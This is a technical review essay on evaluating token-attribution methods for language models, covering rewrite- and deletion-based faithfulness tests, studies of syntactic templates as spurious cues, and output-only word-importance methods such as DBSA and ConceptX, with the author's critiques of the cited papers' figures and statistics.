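On AG-News with the instruction-tuned model, KernelSHAP beat random choice only with the GPT-J rewriter, averaging 37.2% against 39.2%. But the paper also reports that the label changed for only 19% of those texts. If the other 81% each counted as 50%, they alone would contribute 40.5 points to the average, so the 37.2% and 19% figures can't both be right.

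### What it means to need fewer rewrites

The test assumes that the best words to rewrite are the words that the model used, but these can differ. In "a clear sense of purpose", the word "sense" expresses little sentiment on its own, and a model could easily classify the phrase as positive from "clear" and "purpose". But the simplest way to make the phrase negative is to replace "sense" with "lack". An attribution method that gave "sense" a high score would do well in the test, even if the model had ignored the word. The test finds where a change can reverse the output, which is useful to know, but not necessarily which words produced the original output.

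Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh acknowledge that the rewriter may exploit shortcuts in the model being explained. If Gemma labelled any text containing "unfortunately" as negative, a rewriter could reverse almost every prediction by inserting that word in any gap, and all attribution methods would look equally good. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns more generally that model-written test inputs may contain hidden patterns that a model responds to, such as signs that the model wrote the text itself, since models tend to favour their own writing. That particular pattern is unlikely here because the rewriters and Gemma are different models.

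All three tasks are classification, as Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh also point out. Gemma is autoregressive and produces its label as a next token, but it chooses from only two or four options, and the rewriter has been trained to write text for each one. "The keys to the cabinet" would require a rewriter that can steer towards "is" instead of "are". For an open-ended answer of several hundred words, it isn't clear what the rewriter should steer towards.

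A high negative log-likelihood is also weak evidence that the model's output is unreliable. The network that Gulordava and colleagues tested usually chose the right verb form even in nonsense sentences. The measure detects strange text, but it doesn't show whether the strangeness affected the prediction. Having people label the damaged reviews would be a more direct check. If Gemma still agreed with them whenever enough of the review was left to judge, the damage would matter less than the percentages suggest.

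### Fluent changes and controlled changes

Fluency doesn't make a change controlled. The rewriter may use any words that produce the foil label, so one rewrite can change the topic, the tense, the number of a noun and the sentence structure together. It also writes out the whole text again, so it could alter the length, or even words outside the gaps. Four changes to the cabinet sentence show that naturalness and control can come apart:

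| Changed text | Reads naturally | Changes mainly one property |
|---|---|---|
| The key to the cabinet | Yes | Yes, number |
| The carpenter beside the cabinet | Yes | No |
| The clocks to the cabinet | No | Yes, meaning |
| The to the cabinet | No | No |

The first two changes would both make a good model switch from "are" to "is", but only the first shows that the noun's number was responsible. After the second, the cause could be the number, the switch from an object to a person, or the new preposition. A test that counts reversals can't distinguish these causes, and Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh didn't design theirs to do so. They wanted to know whether an attribution method had found the right places in the text, and which property of a word caused the reversal matters less for that purpose.

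To find a replacement that is both natural and closely matched to the original word, a researcher could ask a rewriter for many candidates, keep those with the same number of tokens and the same grammatical form, and then discard any to which the model assigns too low a probability. Plenty will probably remain for a common noun, but there may be none for a verb that needs a particular kind of object, or for a function word like "of". The researcher then has to give up either the close match or naturalness. If the question is which property mattered, I would give up naturalness first, provided that a control sentence of similar strangeness shows how much the strangeness alone contributes.

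### The same explanation under two replacements

Even without a trained rewriter, the choice of replacement can change how an explanation is judged. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested the same attribution scores twice, once by deleting the unimportant words and once by replacing them with words drawn from other texts. In their example, "a gorgeous witty seductive movie", the explanation picks "gorgeous" and "seductive". Deletion leaves "gorgeous seductive", and replacement gives "gorgeous a seductive an".

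Their score is the share of the model's original signal that survives:

(score with only the chosen words kept − score for an empty text) ÷ (score for the full text − score for an empty text)

The full text scores 0.78 for "positive" and an empty text scores 0.50. Deleting words gives 0.72, so the normalized score is (0.72 − 0.50) ÷ (0.78 − 0.50), or 0.79. Replacing them gives 0.61, for a normalized score of 0.39. Basu and Chakraborty then repeat the test with 50 random word sets of the same size and report how many the explanation beats, which they call its win rate.

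Across four tasks and seven models with up to 8 billion parameters, the deletion and replacement tests often agreed, but not always. When Llama-3.2 had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, explanations based on its attention weights had a win rate of 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with replacement. Gradient explanations for the same model and task stayed at about 83% to 84%, so attention did slightly better than gradients with deletion but much worse with replacement. With deletion, 18 of 56 combinations of model, task and attribution method did worse than random words.

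Basu and Chakraborty present replacement as closer to normal text than deletion. Its length is closer, but a replacement such as "gorgeous a seductive an" is not fluent. They concede that every intervention creates inputs the model wasn't trained on, and recommend reporting the results of both deletion and replacement. Agreement between the two strengthens the evidence, while a gap shows how much the result depends on the choice of intervention.

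*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* sets a stricter standard. It calls attribution scores faithful only if they predict the effects of a stated family of changes within a stated tolerance, and if the model was trained on, or specifically adjusted for, inputs changed in that way. Unlike deletions, markers and random words, fluent rewrites come fairly close to meeting the second condition, because language models are trained on a great deal of fluent text.

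### How HETA was tested

Most evaluations in 2026 still damage the text. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* is a good example because it proposes an elaborate attribution method for autoregressive models and tests it in many ways. The score of each token is a product:

score = flow × (0.5 × curvature + 0.5 × information)

Flow estimates how much of the attention leading to the predicted token comes from the token being scored. Curvature measures how quickly the gradients change. Information measures how much the model's predictions change when zeros, an average vector or a special marker replace the token's vector. The method's own score is therefore partly the kind of perturbation score that Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh warn about.

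The paper's main tests use two measures called Soft-NC and Soft-NS. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (Zhao and Aletras, 2023) introduced them to avoid removing whole words, and *ReAGent* (2024) adapted them to generative models. For a word with an importance of 0.8, Soft-NC sets each number in the word's vector to zero with a probability of 0.8, which should make the prediction much worse if the explanation is good. Soft-NS instead keeps each number with that probability, which should preserve the prediction if the explanation is good.

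This is gentler than deletion, but a vector with random zeros doesn't correspond to any word, so it isn't obviously closer to what the model was trained on. Zhao and Aletras tested how often their measures rate real attribution scores above random ones, using BERT-type classifiers. Soft-NC did so 52.9% of the time and Soft-NS 46.2%, compared with 39.4% and 34.9% for the older measures, which remove whole words. The soft versions are better, but choosing at random would give 50% if there were no ties.

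Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found another fault in Soft-NS. A method's average attribution score determines how much of the text is kept. If one method's scores average 0.6 and another's 0.2, Soft-NS keeps about 60% of the input for the first and 20% for the second, so the first may score better just because the model sees more of the text. They correct this by raising all of a method's scores to a power that brings the average to a fixed value. For example, squaring scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 lowers their average from 0.50 to 0.36. In their comparison on Llama and Mistral models, no method was best overall on the corrected Soft-NS.

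In a test on GPT-J where distracting sentences separate related words such as "Japan" and "Tokyo", HETA's reported Soft-NC is 10.3, and the next best method's is 2.05. I find these figures hard to interpret. Soft-NC can't be negative under the formula in *ReAGent*, yet the HETA paper gives attention rollout, which combines attention weights across layers, a score of exactly −1.48 on all three datasets with Llama-3.1 70B.

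The test on the assembled passages has a similar problem. It adds up the scores in the part of the passage that contains the answer and subtracts the total for the irrelevant part. The paper says that the scores for a passage sum to 1, and HETA's scores are never negative, so the result can't exceed 1, but the paper reports 4.80 for GPT-J.

When the program simply deletes tokens, from the most to the least important, HETA scores 44.0, the runner-up 43.1 and integrated gradients 40.8. HETA still leads, but by a few per cent rather than a factor of five.

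Another of the paper's tests is closer to a controlled change. It rephrases active sentences as passive ones, matches up the words and compares their rankings. The rank correlation was 0.91 for HETA and between 0.54 and 0.72 for versions of it with parts removed or simplified. The rephrasing changes the grammar while keeping the meaning almost the same, which is hard to do. But a passive sentence usually has extra words and a different order, so the rephrasing also directly affects the scores. A method that always ranked nouns and verbs above "the" and "by" would get a high correlation too, even though its rankings would give no information about the model.

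### Padding in September 2026

*Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) evaluates attribution for models that answer questions about images. The model first writes out its reasoning and an answer, which the researchers then keep fixed. They rank the parts of the image and the words of the question by importance, divide them into at most 20 groups, and remove the groups one at a time, starting with the most important. They blur the removed parts of the image and replace the removed words with the padding token. After each step, they measure how likely the model is to produce its original response. A second test starts with everything removed and restores the groups in the same order.

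Padding isn't a neutral blank for these models, so the question turns into strange text as the test replaces more words. Keeping the response fixed may also hide some of the effect of replacing them. If the model began its reasoning by repeating the question, those words are still in its context when it predicts the rest.

People probably still use the practice because it takes little compute and works for any output. Testing twenty groups takes 21 runs of the model, and there is no second model to train or foil to choose. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's approach needs a rewriter for each dataset, and they admit that it takes a lot of compute when texts are long.

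HETA, one of the seven existing methods in this comparison, did much less well than in its own paper, but the models and tasks are different, so this doesn't refute the earlier results. When the researchers ranked image parts and words together, attention rollout beat HETA on five of six benchmarks in the restoring test, while HETA beat attention rollout on five of six in the removing test. The two tests use the same rankings and padding and differ only in whether they remove or restore, yet they lead to opposite conclusions about which method is more faithful.

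Yuan and colleagues' own method came first on every benchmark. It also uses padding to set how much weight the image and the question get, which might give it an unfair advantage in a test that uses padding. The advantage seems small, because without that step its average score in the restoring test fell only from 0.610 to 0.602. Repeating the comparison with fluent replacements for the question words would show whether the rest of its lead depends on padding.

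## Questions that keep their sentence pattern and lose their meaning

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh used fluent rewriting to keep nonsense out of their test, but Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) used nonsense on purpose in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*. When they asked a trained model "Where is Paris located?", it correctly answered "France", and it gave the same answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?"

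Both questions have an adverb, a verb, a name and a participle in the same order, but the second has no meaning. Grammar alone determined the right answer in the nonsense sentences of the agreement tests, but nothing in this question makes a country the right answer. Shaib and colleagues suspected that the model had linked the sentence pattern to questions about geography. The model could also have answered "France" just because "Paris" and "France" often appear together, so they designed an experiment to separate these explanations.

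### Patterns that recur in one subject area

A part-of-speech tag labels a word as a noun, verb, adjective and so on. A syntactic template is a sequence of these tags that recurs often in a collection of texts. In an earlier paper, *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024) looked for templates of four to eight tags. For example, "a romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class" have the same tags, although the only word they share is "a". About 76% of the templates in model-written text also appeared in the models' pre-training data, compared with 35% for human-written text. At the first saved stage of its training, the model OLMo could already predict these patterns more easily than other six-word sequences.

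A template can become a misleading clue if it is much more common in one subject area than in the training data as a whole. The 2025 paper calls this a spurious correlation, meaning a regularity in the data that has nothing to do with what the task requires. Bayes' rule shows how much the pattern reveals:

p(area | pattern) = p(area) × p(pattern | area) ÷ p(pattern)

Suppose that 5% of the training prompts are about geography, and that 30% of those have a certain sentence pattern, but only 2% of all training prompts do. Without considering what its words mean, the chance that a prompt with this pattern is about geography is then 0.05 × 0.30 ÷ 0.02 = 75%. Using the pattern as a clue can therefore help a model predict the answers in training.

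### Five versions of each prompt

Shaib and colleagues wrote every prompt in five versions. The table shows the versions for Paris and for one prompt from their training experiment, where X is a place name and the model has to supply the country.

| Version | Question about Paris | Prompt from the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Where is Paris located? | X is generally understood to have a fundamental association with |
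| Synonym | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | X is broadly accepted to have a significant connection to |
| Antonym | Where is Paris undefined? | X is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with |
| Random words | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | X operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under |
| Paraphrase | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | One would be correct to state that a fundamental association exists between X and |

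The first four versions are supposed to have the same sequence of tags. The synonym version also keeps the meaning, but the antonym and random-word versions do not. The paraphrase keeps the meaning and changes the sequence.

### Giving each kind of fact its own pattern

To control the training data, Shaib and colleagues trained OLMo-2, a family of open models, on 21,606 examples built from facts in Wikipedia. The facts covered 17 relations, such as a place's country, a person's occupation or a work's genre. Each relation had its own sentence pattern, so countries appeared only in sentences like "X is generally understood to have a fundamental association with". They used models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters, each in a base and an instruction-trained version.

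They then tested each fact in its own pattern and in the pattern of another relation. For example, they put a place and its country into the genre pattern, "X — in the most straightforward terms — evidently shares an established relationship with". The second test is needed because a model could do well with the original pattern either by having learned the fact or by relying on the pattern. If it has learned that Paris goes with France, an equally vague sentence with a different structure should produce the same answer. If it relies on the pattern, it should tend to give an answer that suits the other relation.

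Here is the accuracy of the instruction-trained 13B model:

| Version | Fact in its own pattern | Fact in another relation's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonym | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonym | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Random words | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase | 0.84 | 0.50 |

The smaller models and the base versions gave similar results. On the exact wording, changing to another relation's pattern lowered accuracy by an average of 51 percentage points across the six models.

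### Random words and antonyms

The six models answered only 7% to 28% of the random-word prompts correctly, even when the fact was in its own sentence pattern, so the Paris example is not typical of this experiment. These figures don't support the claim in an MIT News article by Adam Zewe that models "often" answered correctly even when the question was complete nonsense.

The random-word results are also evidence that the models had not linked the tag sequence itself to a subject. If they had, random words in the right pattern should have worked better than random words in the wrong one, but they didn't in any of the six models. Many of the wrong answers were reasonable ways to continue a strange sentence. After "Luminous staplers hover beneath Langarud County violently evaporates inside", one model wrote "a white light" instead of "Iran".

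The better evidence that meaning mattered little is that the 13B model's accuracy was 0.93 on both the synonym and antonym versions. If the model had relied on the sentence's claim about X, changing "have a fundamental association" to "lack a superficial detachment" should have made some difference.

However, this antonym prompt doesn't clearly reverse the meaning. Something that lacks detachment is attached, so the two negatives largely cancel out. Another antonym prompt, "Common ignorance suggests that X rarely connects to", is closer to a reversal, but it has no definite right answer. Many places could complete this prompt for Paris, and a model might still choose France because the two names are closely associated.

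Besides the tags, the antonym version keeps "is", "to", "a" and "with" where they were in the exact version, whereas the random-word version keeps only "to". The models may therefore have recognised these function words. Lupyan and Yang found that GPT-5.1 recovered the meaning of passages with invented words better when function words made up more of the text, so function words can be informative even when the content words are not.

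A sixth version could test this by keeping the original function words and replacing only the content words, as in "X is bleakly frozen to squeeze a purple happiness with". If accuracy rose to near 0.93, the function words would probably be responsible. If it stayed near 0.13, the models must have been using something in the antonyms, perhaps their meaning.

The paraphrases suggest that particular words mattered too. They don't have the trained pattern, yet the 13B model's accuracy still fell from 0.84 to 0.50 when the paraphrase belonged to another relation, so the model must have used something else to identify the relation. In the country example, the paraphrase keeps the phrase "fundamental association" from the training prompt. Accuracy on paraphrases of the right relation also rose with model size, from 0.53 for the 1B instruction-trained model to 0.75 for the 7B and 0.84 for the 13B.

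### Was the pattern a false clue?

Shaib and colleagues deliberately made the training prompts vague. "X is located in" would have revealed that the answer was a place, so they wrote sentences that linked X to Y without specifying how. But then the model's only clues to which fact they wanted were X itself and the sentence's wording and pattern.

Some answers counted as wrong are therefore sensible. In one test, the expected answer for the United Kingdom was "London", because the pair came from a list of capitals. The model answered "England" when the prompt had the country pattern, "United Kingdom is generally understood to have a fundamental association with". The United Kingdom does have a fundamental association with England, and nothing in the prompt indicates that the answer should be a capital.

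The drop from 0.94 to 0.40 is good evidence that models learn to link wording with subject areas when the training data contain few other clues, but much weaker evidence that they would follow the sentence pattern when the meaning clearly calls for a different answer. The paper describes a better test of the second claim, using a question about the food of Paris written in the pattern of a geography question. The right answer might be "croissant", and "France" would be a real mistake. Training a model on ordinary geography questions in one pattern and food questions in another, then swapping the patterns, would put pattern and meaning in direct conflict.

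Sentence patterns can also be clues to the topic. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a sports story with invented words, including "88 plonges for 884 spelchs", and the model restored "88 receptions for 884 yards". The sentence structure and the numbers were enough to suggest American football. Using a pattern this way is a fault only if the model gives it more weight than better evidence.

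### Profiles that separate the explanations

The five versions are most informative when compared with one another, because different explanations predict different combinations of high and low scores. Shaib and colleagues describe these combinations as profiles:

| What the model relies on | Its own area's pattern | Another area's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| The meaning, as it should | High on exact, synonym and paraphrase, low on antonym and random words | The same |
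| A memorised fact | High on all five | High on all five |
| A memorised prompt | High on exact only | Not needed to identify this case |
| Particular words | High on exact and synonym, low on antonym and random words | Low |
| The sentence pattern | High on exact, synonym, antonym and random words | Low |

A model that always outputs "France" after seeing "Paris" would do well in every version because it doesn't need the rest of the question. A model that has memorised whole prompts would fail when a synonym replaced a word. The last two rows differ only in the antonym and random-word versions, so the case for reliance on sentence patterns depends on those two versions.

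The 13B model's results don't match any row. Its high score on antonyms is consistent with relying on the sentence pattern, but its low score on random words is consistent with relying on particular words. Shaib and colleagues interpret the antonym result as syntax overriding meaning, and suggest that the models become somewhat sensitive to meaning again once the sentence stops being fluent. It seems at least as likely that the models had learned a mixture of function words, typical phrases and word order, which the antonyms mostly preserved and the random words destroyed.

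The paper also proposes a numerical score for each area:

score = average p(right answer) with the meaning broken + average p(right answer) with the meaning kept

Shaib and colleagues attribute a result to a link between pattern and area only if the model does well when the prompt keeps its meaning and much worse when another area's pattern replaces the original one.

A model can meet these conditions and still rely on words. Suppose that when a question uses its own area's pattern, the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.90 if the meaning is intact and 0.10 if it is broken, which add up to a score of 1.00. With another area's pattern, the probabilities are 0.40 and 0.10, for a score of 0.50. The model meets both conditions even though it gives the right answer to a meaningless question a probability of only 0.10. The two averages are therefore worth reporting separately.

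### Tests on existing models

Shaib and colleagues then tested models that others had trained. They took prompts from FlanV2, a collection of training examples made by inserting texts into fixed templates. One of its tasks, Sentiment140, is to label tweets as positive, negative or neutral.

They didn't know exactly which templates each model had seen with which texts, so they sorted the templates by the model's answers. A template counted as "in-domain" for a tweet if the model labelled the tweet correctly with the template's exact wording, and as "cross-domain" if the model was wrong. They left out tweets that the model labelled correctly with every template, and then ran the other four versions. In each pair of numbers below, the in-domain accuracy comes first.

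| Model, on Sentiment140 | Synonym | Antonym | Random words | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.85 / 0.48 | 0.46 / 0.33 | 0.15 / 0.14 | 0.59 / 0.24 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.00 / 0.44 | 0.50 / 0.44 | 0.25 / 0.44 | 0.88 / 0.67 |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 / 0.36 | 0.50 / 0.14 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.75 / 0.57 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.33 / 0.33 | 0.67 / 0.22 | 0.83 / 0.56 | 0.50 / 0.67 |

GPT-4o's accuracy with synonyms fell from 0.69 to 0.36, but the sorting would produce some of this drop in any model. Suppose a model labels a tweet correctly when asked about its "sentiment" and incorrectly when asked about its "mood". A synonym of either word will probably give the same result as the original, because similar wordings tend to produce similar answers. Accuracy would then appear to drop between subject areas even if the model had never linked a sentence pattern to a subject.

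The samples also appear to be very small. GPT-4o's four in-domain scores fit a sample of 16 prompts, and its cross-domain scores fit 14. If those were the sample sizes, it got 11 of 16 in-domain synonym prompts right and 5 of 14 cross-domain ones, a difference that would arise by chance about one time in seven. Llama's scores fit samples of only six and nine prompts.

OLMo-2-7B is the only one of these models known to have been trained on the tasks. Shaib and colleagues say its profile suggests it relies on the sentence pattern, but the scores in the table look more like reliance on words. It did well with synonyms, much worse with antonyms and very badly with random words.

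A correct answer to a nonsense question is also harder to interpret here than in the Paris example, because the prompts still contain the tweet and, at least in the published examples, the options "positive, negative, neutral". Anyone could guess the task from a tweet followed by those three words. On E-SNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, GPT-4o scored 0.89 with random words and only 0.44 with synonyms in the in-domain group. Both versions keep the sentence pattern, so the pattern can't explain the difference in scores.

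Llama-4-Maverick's scores on E-SNLI hardly differed between the two groups of templates, falling from 0.84 to 0.81 with synonyms and staying at 0.53 with antonyms. Shaib and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had memorised the answers. But if it had, its accuracy should have stayed high whatever the wording, including with antonyms. The two groups of templates may instead have conveyed the task to the model about equally well.

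The best match to the pattern profile comes from a news summarisation task called Newsroom:

| GPT-4o on Newsroom | In-domain | Cross-domain |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| Antonym | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| Random words | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Paraphrase | 0.70 | 0.62 |

Accuracy dropped a lot in the three versions that keep the pattern and only slightly in the paraphrases. The cross-domain scores are consistent with a sample of only eight prompts, and the sorting problem applies here too. On the same task, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy with antonyms rose from 0.47 to 0.70.

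Shaib and colleagues also found that sentence patterns could affect whether a model refused a harmful request.

### Tags as a stand-in for syntax

A sequence of part-of-speech tags describes a sentence's grammar only roughly. "The student met the teacher in the library" and "The student met the teacher of the class" have the same tags, but "in the library" normally describes the meeting, while "of the class" describes the teacher. Sentences with different tags can also have much the same grammar, since adding an adverb changes the tag sequence but leaves most of the grammatical relations intact. Shaib and colleagues acknowledge that syntax and meaning are hard to separate completely, and they chose tag patterns because one pattern can fit many meanings.

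Even the tags in the Paris example don't match exactly. The paper's fine-grained tag set has one tag for question adverbs such as "where" and another for ordinary adverbs such as "quickly". It also has different tags for "is", a third-person singular form, and "sit". The two questions share a pattern only under broader labels like "adverb" and "verb".

Some of the antonyms are odd words rather than true opposites. "Undefined" isn't the opposite of "located", and a model might reasonably treat "Where is Paris undefined?" as a slip and answer the question the user probably meant. The question could even make sense to someone checking a faulty map database, unlike "settling dog transparent", which Olsen and Padó give as an example of pure nonsense. So the antonym and random-word versions of the Paris question probably differ in kind as well as in degree.

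The antonym prompts for tweets contain clearer reversals. When asked "What is not the attitude of this bulletin?" about a tweet labelled positive, GPT-4o-mini answered "positive". This is wrong if the question is taken literally, and it suggests that the model gave too little weight to "not". Such questions are a better test of whether a model uses meaning, though inserting "not" into a question usually also changes its tag sequence.

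### Evidence from newer models

As of December 2026, no one appears to have repeated the experiment on models released this year. Shaib and colleagues did not test reasoning models. Zewe reports that the team wants to study these next, along with possible remedies such as training data with more varied sentence patterns.

*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest later evidence. It studies what models pick up by accident in post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and then gave 5+8=13 as the correct answer. Some feature of the question apparently triggered a habit of contradicting the user.

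Murray and colleagues traced a similar mistake in Tülu 3, an open model, to its public training data. The data included about 250 questions with a false premise, such as "When did James Watt invent the airplane?", and trained the model to reject them. Tülu 3 then also rejected true premises in questions of the same form, and denied that Benjamin Franklin had invented the lightning rod.

To test the cause, the researchers trained models with different numbers of these examples. Removing rejections of false premises, or adding correct answers to questions with true premises, made the models less likely to deny true facts. The models still rejected more than 90% of the false premises. This is stronger evidence about cause than the tests on GPT-4o, because the researchers changed the training data and the behaviour changed with it. But the questions share both a sentence pattern and words such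 as "when", "did" and "invent", so the experiment can't show which of these the models used.

In another test, they restyled 1,500 logic questions to look like the data-extraction tasks in Tülu 3's training set, with headings such as "Context:". Tülu 3's answers became 70% shorter on average, and its accuracy fell by 14%. Qwen2-7B, which had different training data, served as a control and showed only minor changes. If the new style had simply made the questions harder, Qwen2 should have done much worse too. The tests on GPT-4o and Llama had no such control.

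Stronger models may depend less on wording. *CombEval* (2026) tested models on counting problems written in a fixed template and in a natural rewrite with the same logical structure. Average accuracy was similar for both forms, but GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2 and a version of Gemini 3 Flash solved noticeably fewer problems when a problem counted as solved only if the model got both forms right, rather than just one given form. For GPT-5.5 the difference was only 0.76%.

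This result covers only changes that keep the meaning. A model can pass such a test and still answer a question that has lost its meaning, so the result doesn't show how GPT-5.5 would respond to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?". If a newer model replies that the question makes no sense, that should count as correct. Shaib and colleagues scored only whether the model produced the original answer, so their accuracy figures don't distinguish a model that called the question meaningless from one that gave a different wrong answer.

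## Word importance measured from a model's outputs alone

Shaib and colleagues could test GPT-4o without seeing inside it because each of their prompts had a right answer. A request for legal or medical advice usually has many acceptable answers. A company that hosts a model may also return only the text, and then the user can't compare the model's probabilities for "are" and "is".

Hosted models also usually choose each token partly at random, so two answers may differ by chance rather than because of the changed word. A 200-token answer is the result of 200 predictions, but a user who asks why the model recommended a drug wants one explanation for the whole answer.

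Access to token probabilities can remove the randomness from scoring. The method in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* fixes one answer, feeds its tokens back to the model and records each token's probability. The scores explain only that answer. For randomly sampled text, the researchers used the most frequent answer out of 500.

Without access to a model's probabilities, a researcher has to score the text it generates. *Word Importance Explains How Prompts Affect Language Model Outputs* (Hackmann, Mahmoudian and colleagues, 2024) replaces words in the prompt with underscores and measures the change in a chosen property of the output, such as its bias, reading level or verbosity. This method works well when the researcher already knows which property matters.

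### Forty answers to each prompt

Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, compare the overall meaning of many answers instead. Their method, Distribution-Based Sensitivity Analysis (DBSA), works as follows:

1. Split the prompt into words, numbers and punctuation marks, and ask GPT-4 for a few near-synonyms of each. For "confidential", it suggested "private", "secret" and "classified".
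2. Sample 40 answers to the original prompt and 40 to each version with one word replaced, with up to 256 tokens per answer.
3. Convert every answer into a single vector with an embedding model, which gives similar vectors to texts with similar meanings.
4. Measure the energy distance between the two sets of vectors.
5. Average the result over the word's replacements, and over its positions if it occurs more than once.

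The third step keeps harmless differences in wording from counting as changes. "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy" give the same advice, so their vectors should be close together.

### Why distances within each set are subtracted

The distance between two answers is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their vectors. The energy distance combines three averages of such distances:

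E = 2A − B − C

A is the average distance between an answer to the original prompt and an answer to the changed one. B is the average distance between two answers to the original prompt, and C is the corresponding average for the changed prompt. Aleksić and Milošević (2025) explain in *Two-Sample Testing with Missing Data via Energy Distance* that the subtraction shows whether the two sets are further apart than we would expect from their natural variability.

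Two invented cases show why this matters:

| Prompt | A | B | C | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a poem about the sea | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| What is the usual dose of this drug? | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.16 |

Replacing the word had no measurable effect on the poems, which differ from one another just as much when the prompt stays the same. The answers about the dose are normally almost identical, and the replacement moved them well outside their usual range. Judged by A alone, however, the word would seem to matter more in the poem request.

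Using cosine distance makes E the squared distance between the two sets' average vectors, a side effect that Rauba and colleagues don't mention. Matabuena and Madrid Padilla (2019), in *Energy distance and kernel mean embeddings for two-sample survival testing*, note that an energy distance built on squared Euclidean distances depends only on the gap between the two averages. The same applies here because, for vectors of length 1, cosine distance is half the squared Euclidean distance.

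Suppose every answer to the original prompt hedges between surgery and waiting, while half the answers to the changed prompt recommend surgery and half recommend waiting. This difference would matter a great deal to a patient, but E is zero if the two sets of answers have the same average vector. Euclidean distance avoids this problem. Rauba and colleagues found that it ranked words much as cosine distance did, so the problem may have been rare in their examples.

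### What 3,640 answers buy

Replacing each word of a 30-word prompt in three different ways gives 90 changed prompts. Sampling 40 answers to each requires 3,600 answers, plus 40 for the original prompt. The paper's pseudocode samples new answers to the original prompt for every replacement, which would raise the total to 7,200. Reusing the same 40 original answers requires about half as many, but if they happen to be unusual, they distort all 90 comparisons.

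At 256 tokens each, 3,640 answers total about 930,000 tokens. Embedding them would have cost less than ten cents at January 2025 prices, so generating the answers accounts for nearly all the expense.

Sampling fewer answers saves money but makes the scores noisier. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025), a companion paper by the same researchers, notes that the variance of such an estimate is inversely proportional to the number of samples. Going from 40 answers to 10 therefore quadruples the variance and doubles the typical error.

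Small samples also push the scores up. The published code for DBSA includes each answer's zero distance to itself in B and C, which makes both averages slightly too small. If two answers to the same prompt are typically 0.20 apart, a word with no effect will score about 0.01 on average with 40 samples and 0.04 with 10.

### Testing ninety replacements at once

A permutation test shows whether a score is larger than chance would produce. The program pools the 80 answers, splits them at random into two groups of 40 and recalculates the score, E. It repeats this 500 times, and the p-value is the share of random splits that gave a score at least as large as the real one.

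With 90 replacements and the usual threshold of 0.05, we should expect four or five to pass even if no word has any effect. The companion paper recommends the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.05 ÷ 90, or about 0.0006. The paper also adds 1 to both the count and the number of splits so that a p-value can never be zero. With 500 splits, the smallest possible p-value is then 1/501, or about 0.002, which is above the corrected threshold, so no replacement could pass. The test would need about 1,800 splits, which take more computing time but no new answers.

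A stricter threshold also makes real effects harder to detect. By the companion paper's formula, keeping an 80% chance of detecting a given effect would take about 2.3 times as many samples, or roughly 8,500 answers for the whole prompt.

DBSA averages the p-values of a word's replacements, which is not a substitute for this correction. If three replacements have p-values of 0.01, 0.60 and 0.80, the average is 0.47, which hides the one replacement that may have changed the answers. In the paper's clinical example, none of the five highest-scoring words had a significant effect. Rauba and colleagues say that this confirms the model's stability, but it is weak evidence because averaging can hide a real effect.

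Whether an effect is significant also depends on how it is measured. In the companion paper, Rauba and colleagues put instructions such as "Act as a doctor" or "Act as a child" before a medical question. With their usual measure, which compares the spread of similarity scores, only two of the eight roles had a significant effect. With energy distance, all eight did, although the score was 0.01 for the doctor and 0.14 for the child. Switching from OpenAI's embedding model to any of three others also made all eight significant. Once the prompt reached 800 tokens, they could no longer detect an effect of any role. A single synonym would probably be even harder to detect in a prompt that long.

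Noise may also explain why different models seemed to rely on different words. The correlation between the word rankings of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 was 0.14. The highest correlation between any two models was 0.44, between Mistral-7B and a model specialised in writing prompts for an image generator. Rauba and colleagues interpret the low correlations as real differences between models, but random error in the scores would lower them too. Running the whole procedure twice on one model would show how much of the disagreement is noise.

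### ConceptX

ConceptX, a method from May 2025, also explains whole answers, but it scores only content words. It removes or replaces different combinations of these words, generates an answer for each combination, and measures how similar that answer is to the original one. A word's score is:

score = average similarity when the word is present − average similarity when it is absent

The developers describe this as an estimate of Shapley values. But a plain difference of averages doesn't use Shapley's weights, so the scores can differ from true Shapley values even when every combination is tested. Leaving out function words roughly halves the computing time, but the number of combinations still grows exponentially with the number of words.

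ConceptX can take a word out by deleting it, replacing it with its antonym, or replacing it with a neutral word that fits the grammar. In "Describe the ideal qualities of a leader in a team", the neutral replacements are "mention", "aspects", "individual" and "group". GPT-4o mini chooses the neutral words. It is instructed to avoid synonyms but sometimes produces them anyway, such as "occurring" for "happening" and "methods" for "ways". Antonyms come from a database, and ConceptX uses a random word when the database has none.

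The user can also replace the original answer in this comparison with a single word, such as "woman" or "harmful", or a reference text, such as a stereotyped reply. The score then shows which words in the prompt push the answer towards the meaning of that word or text.

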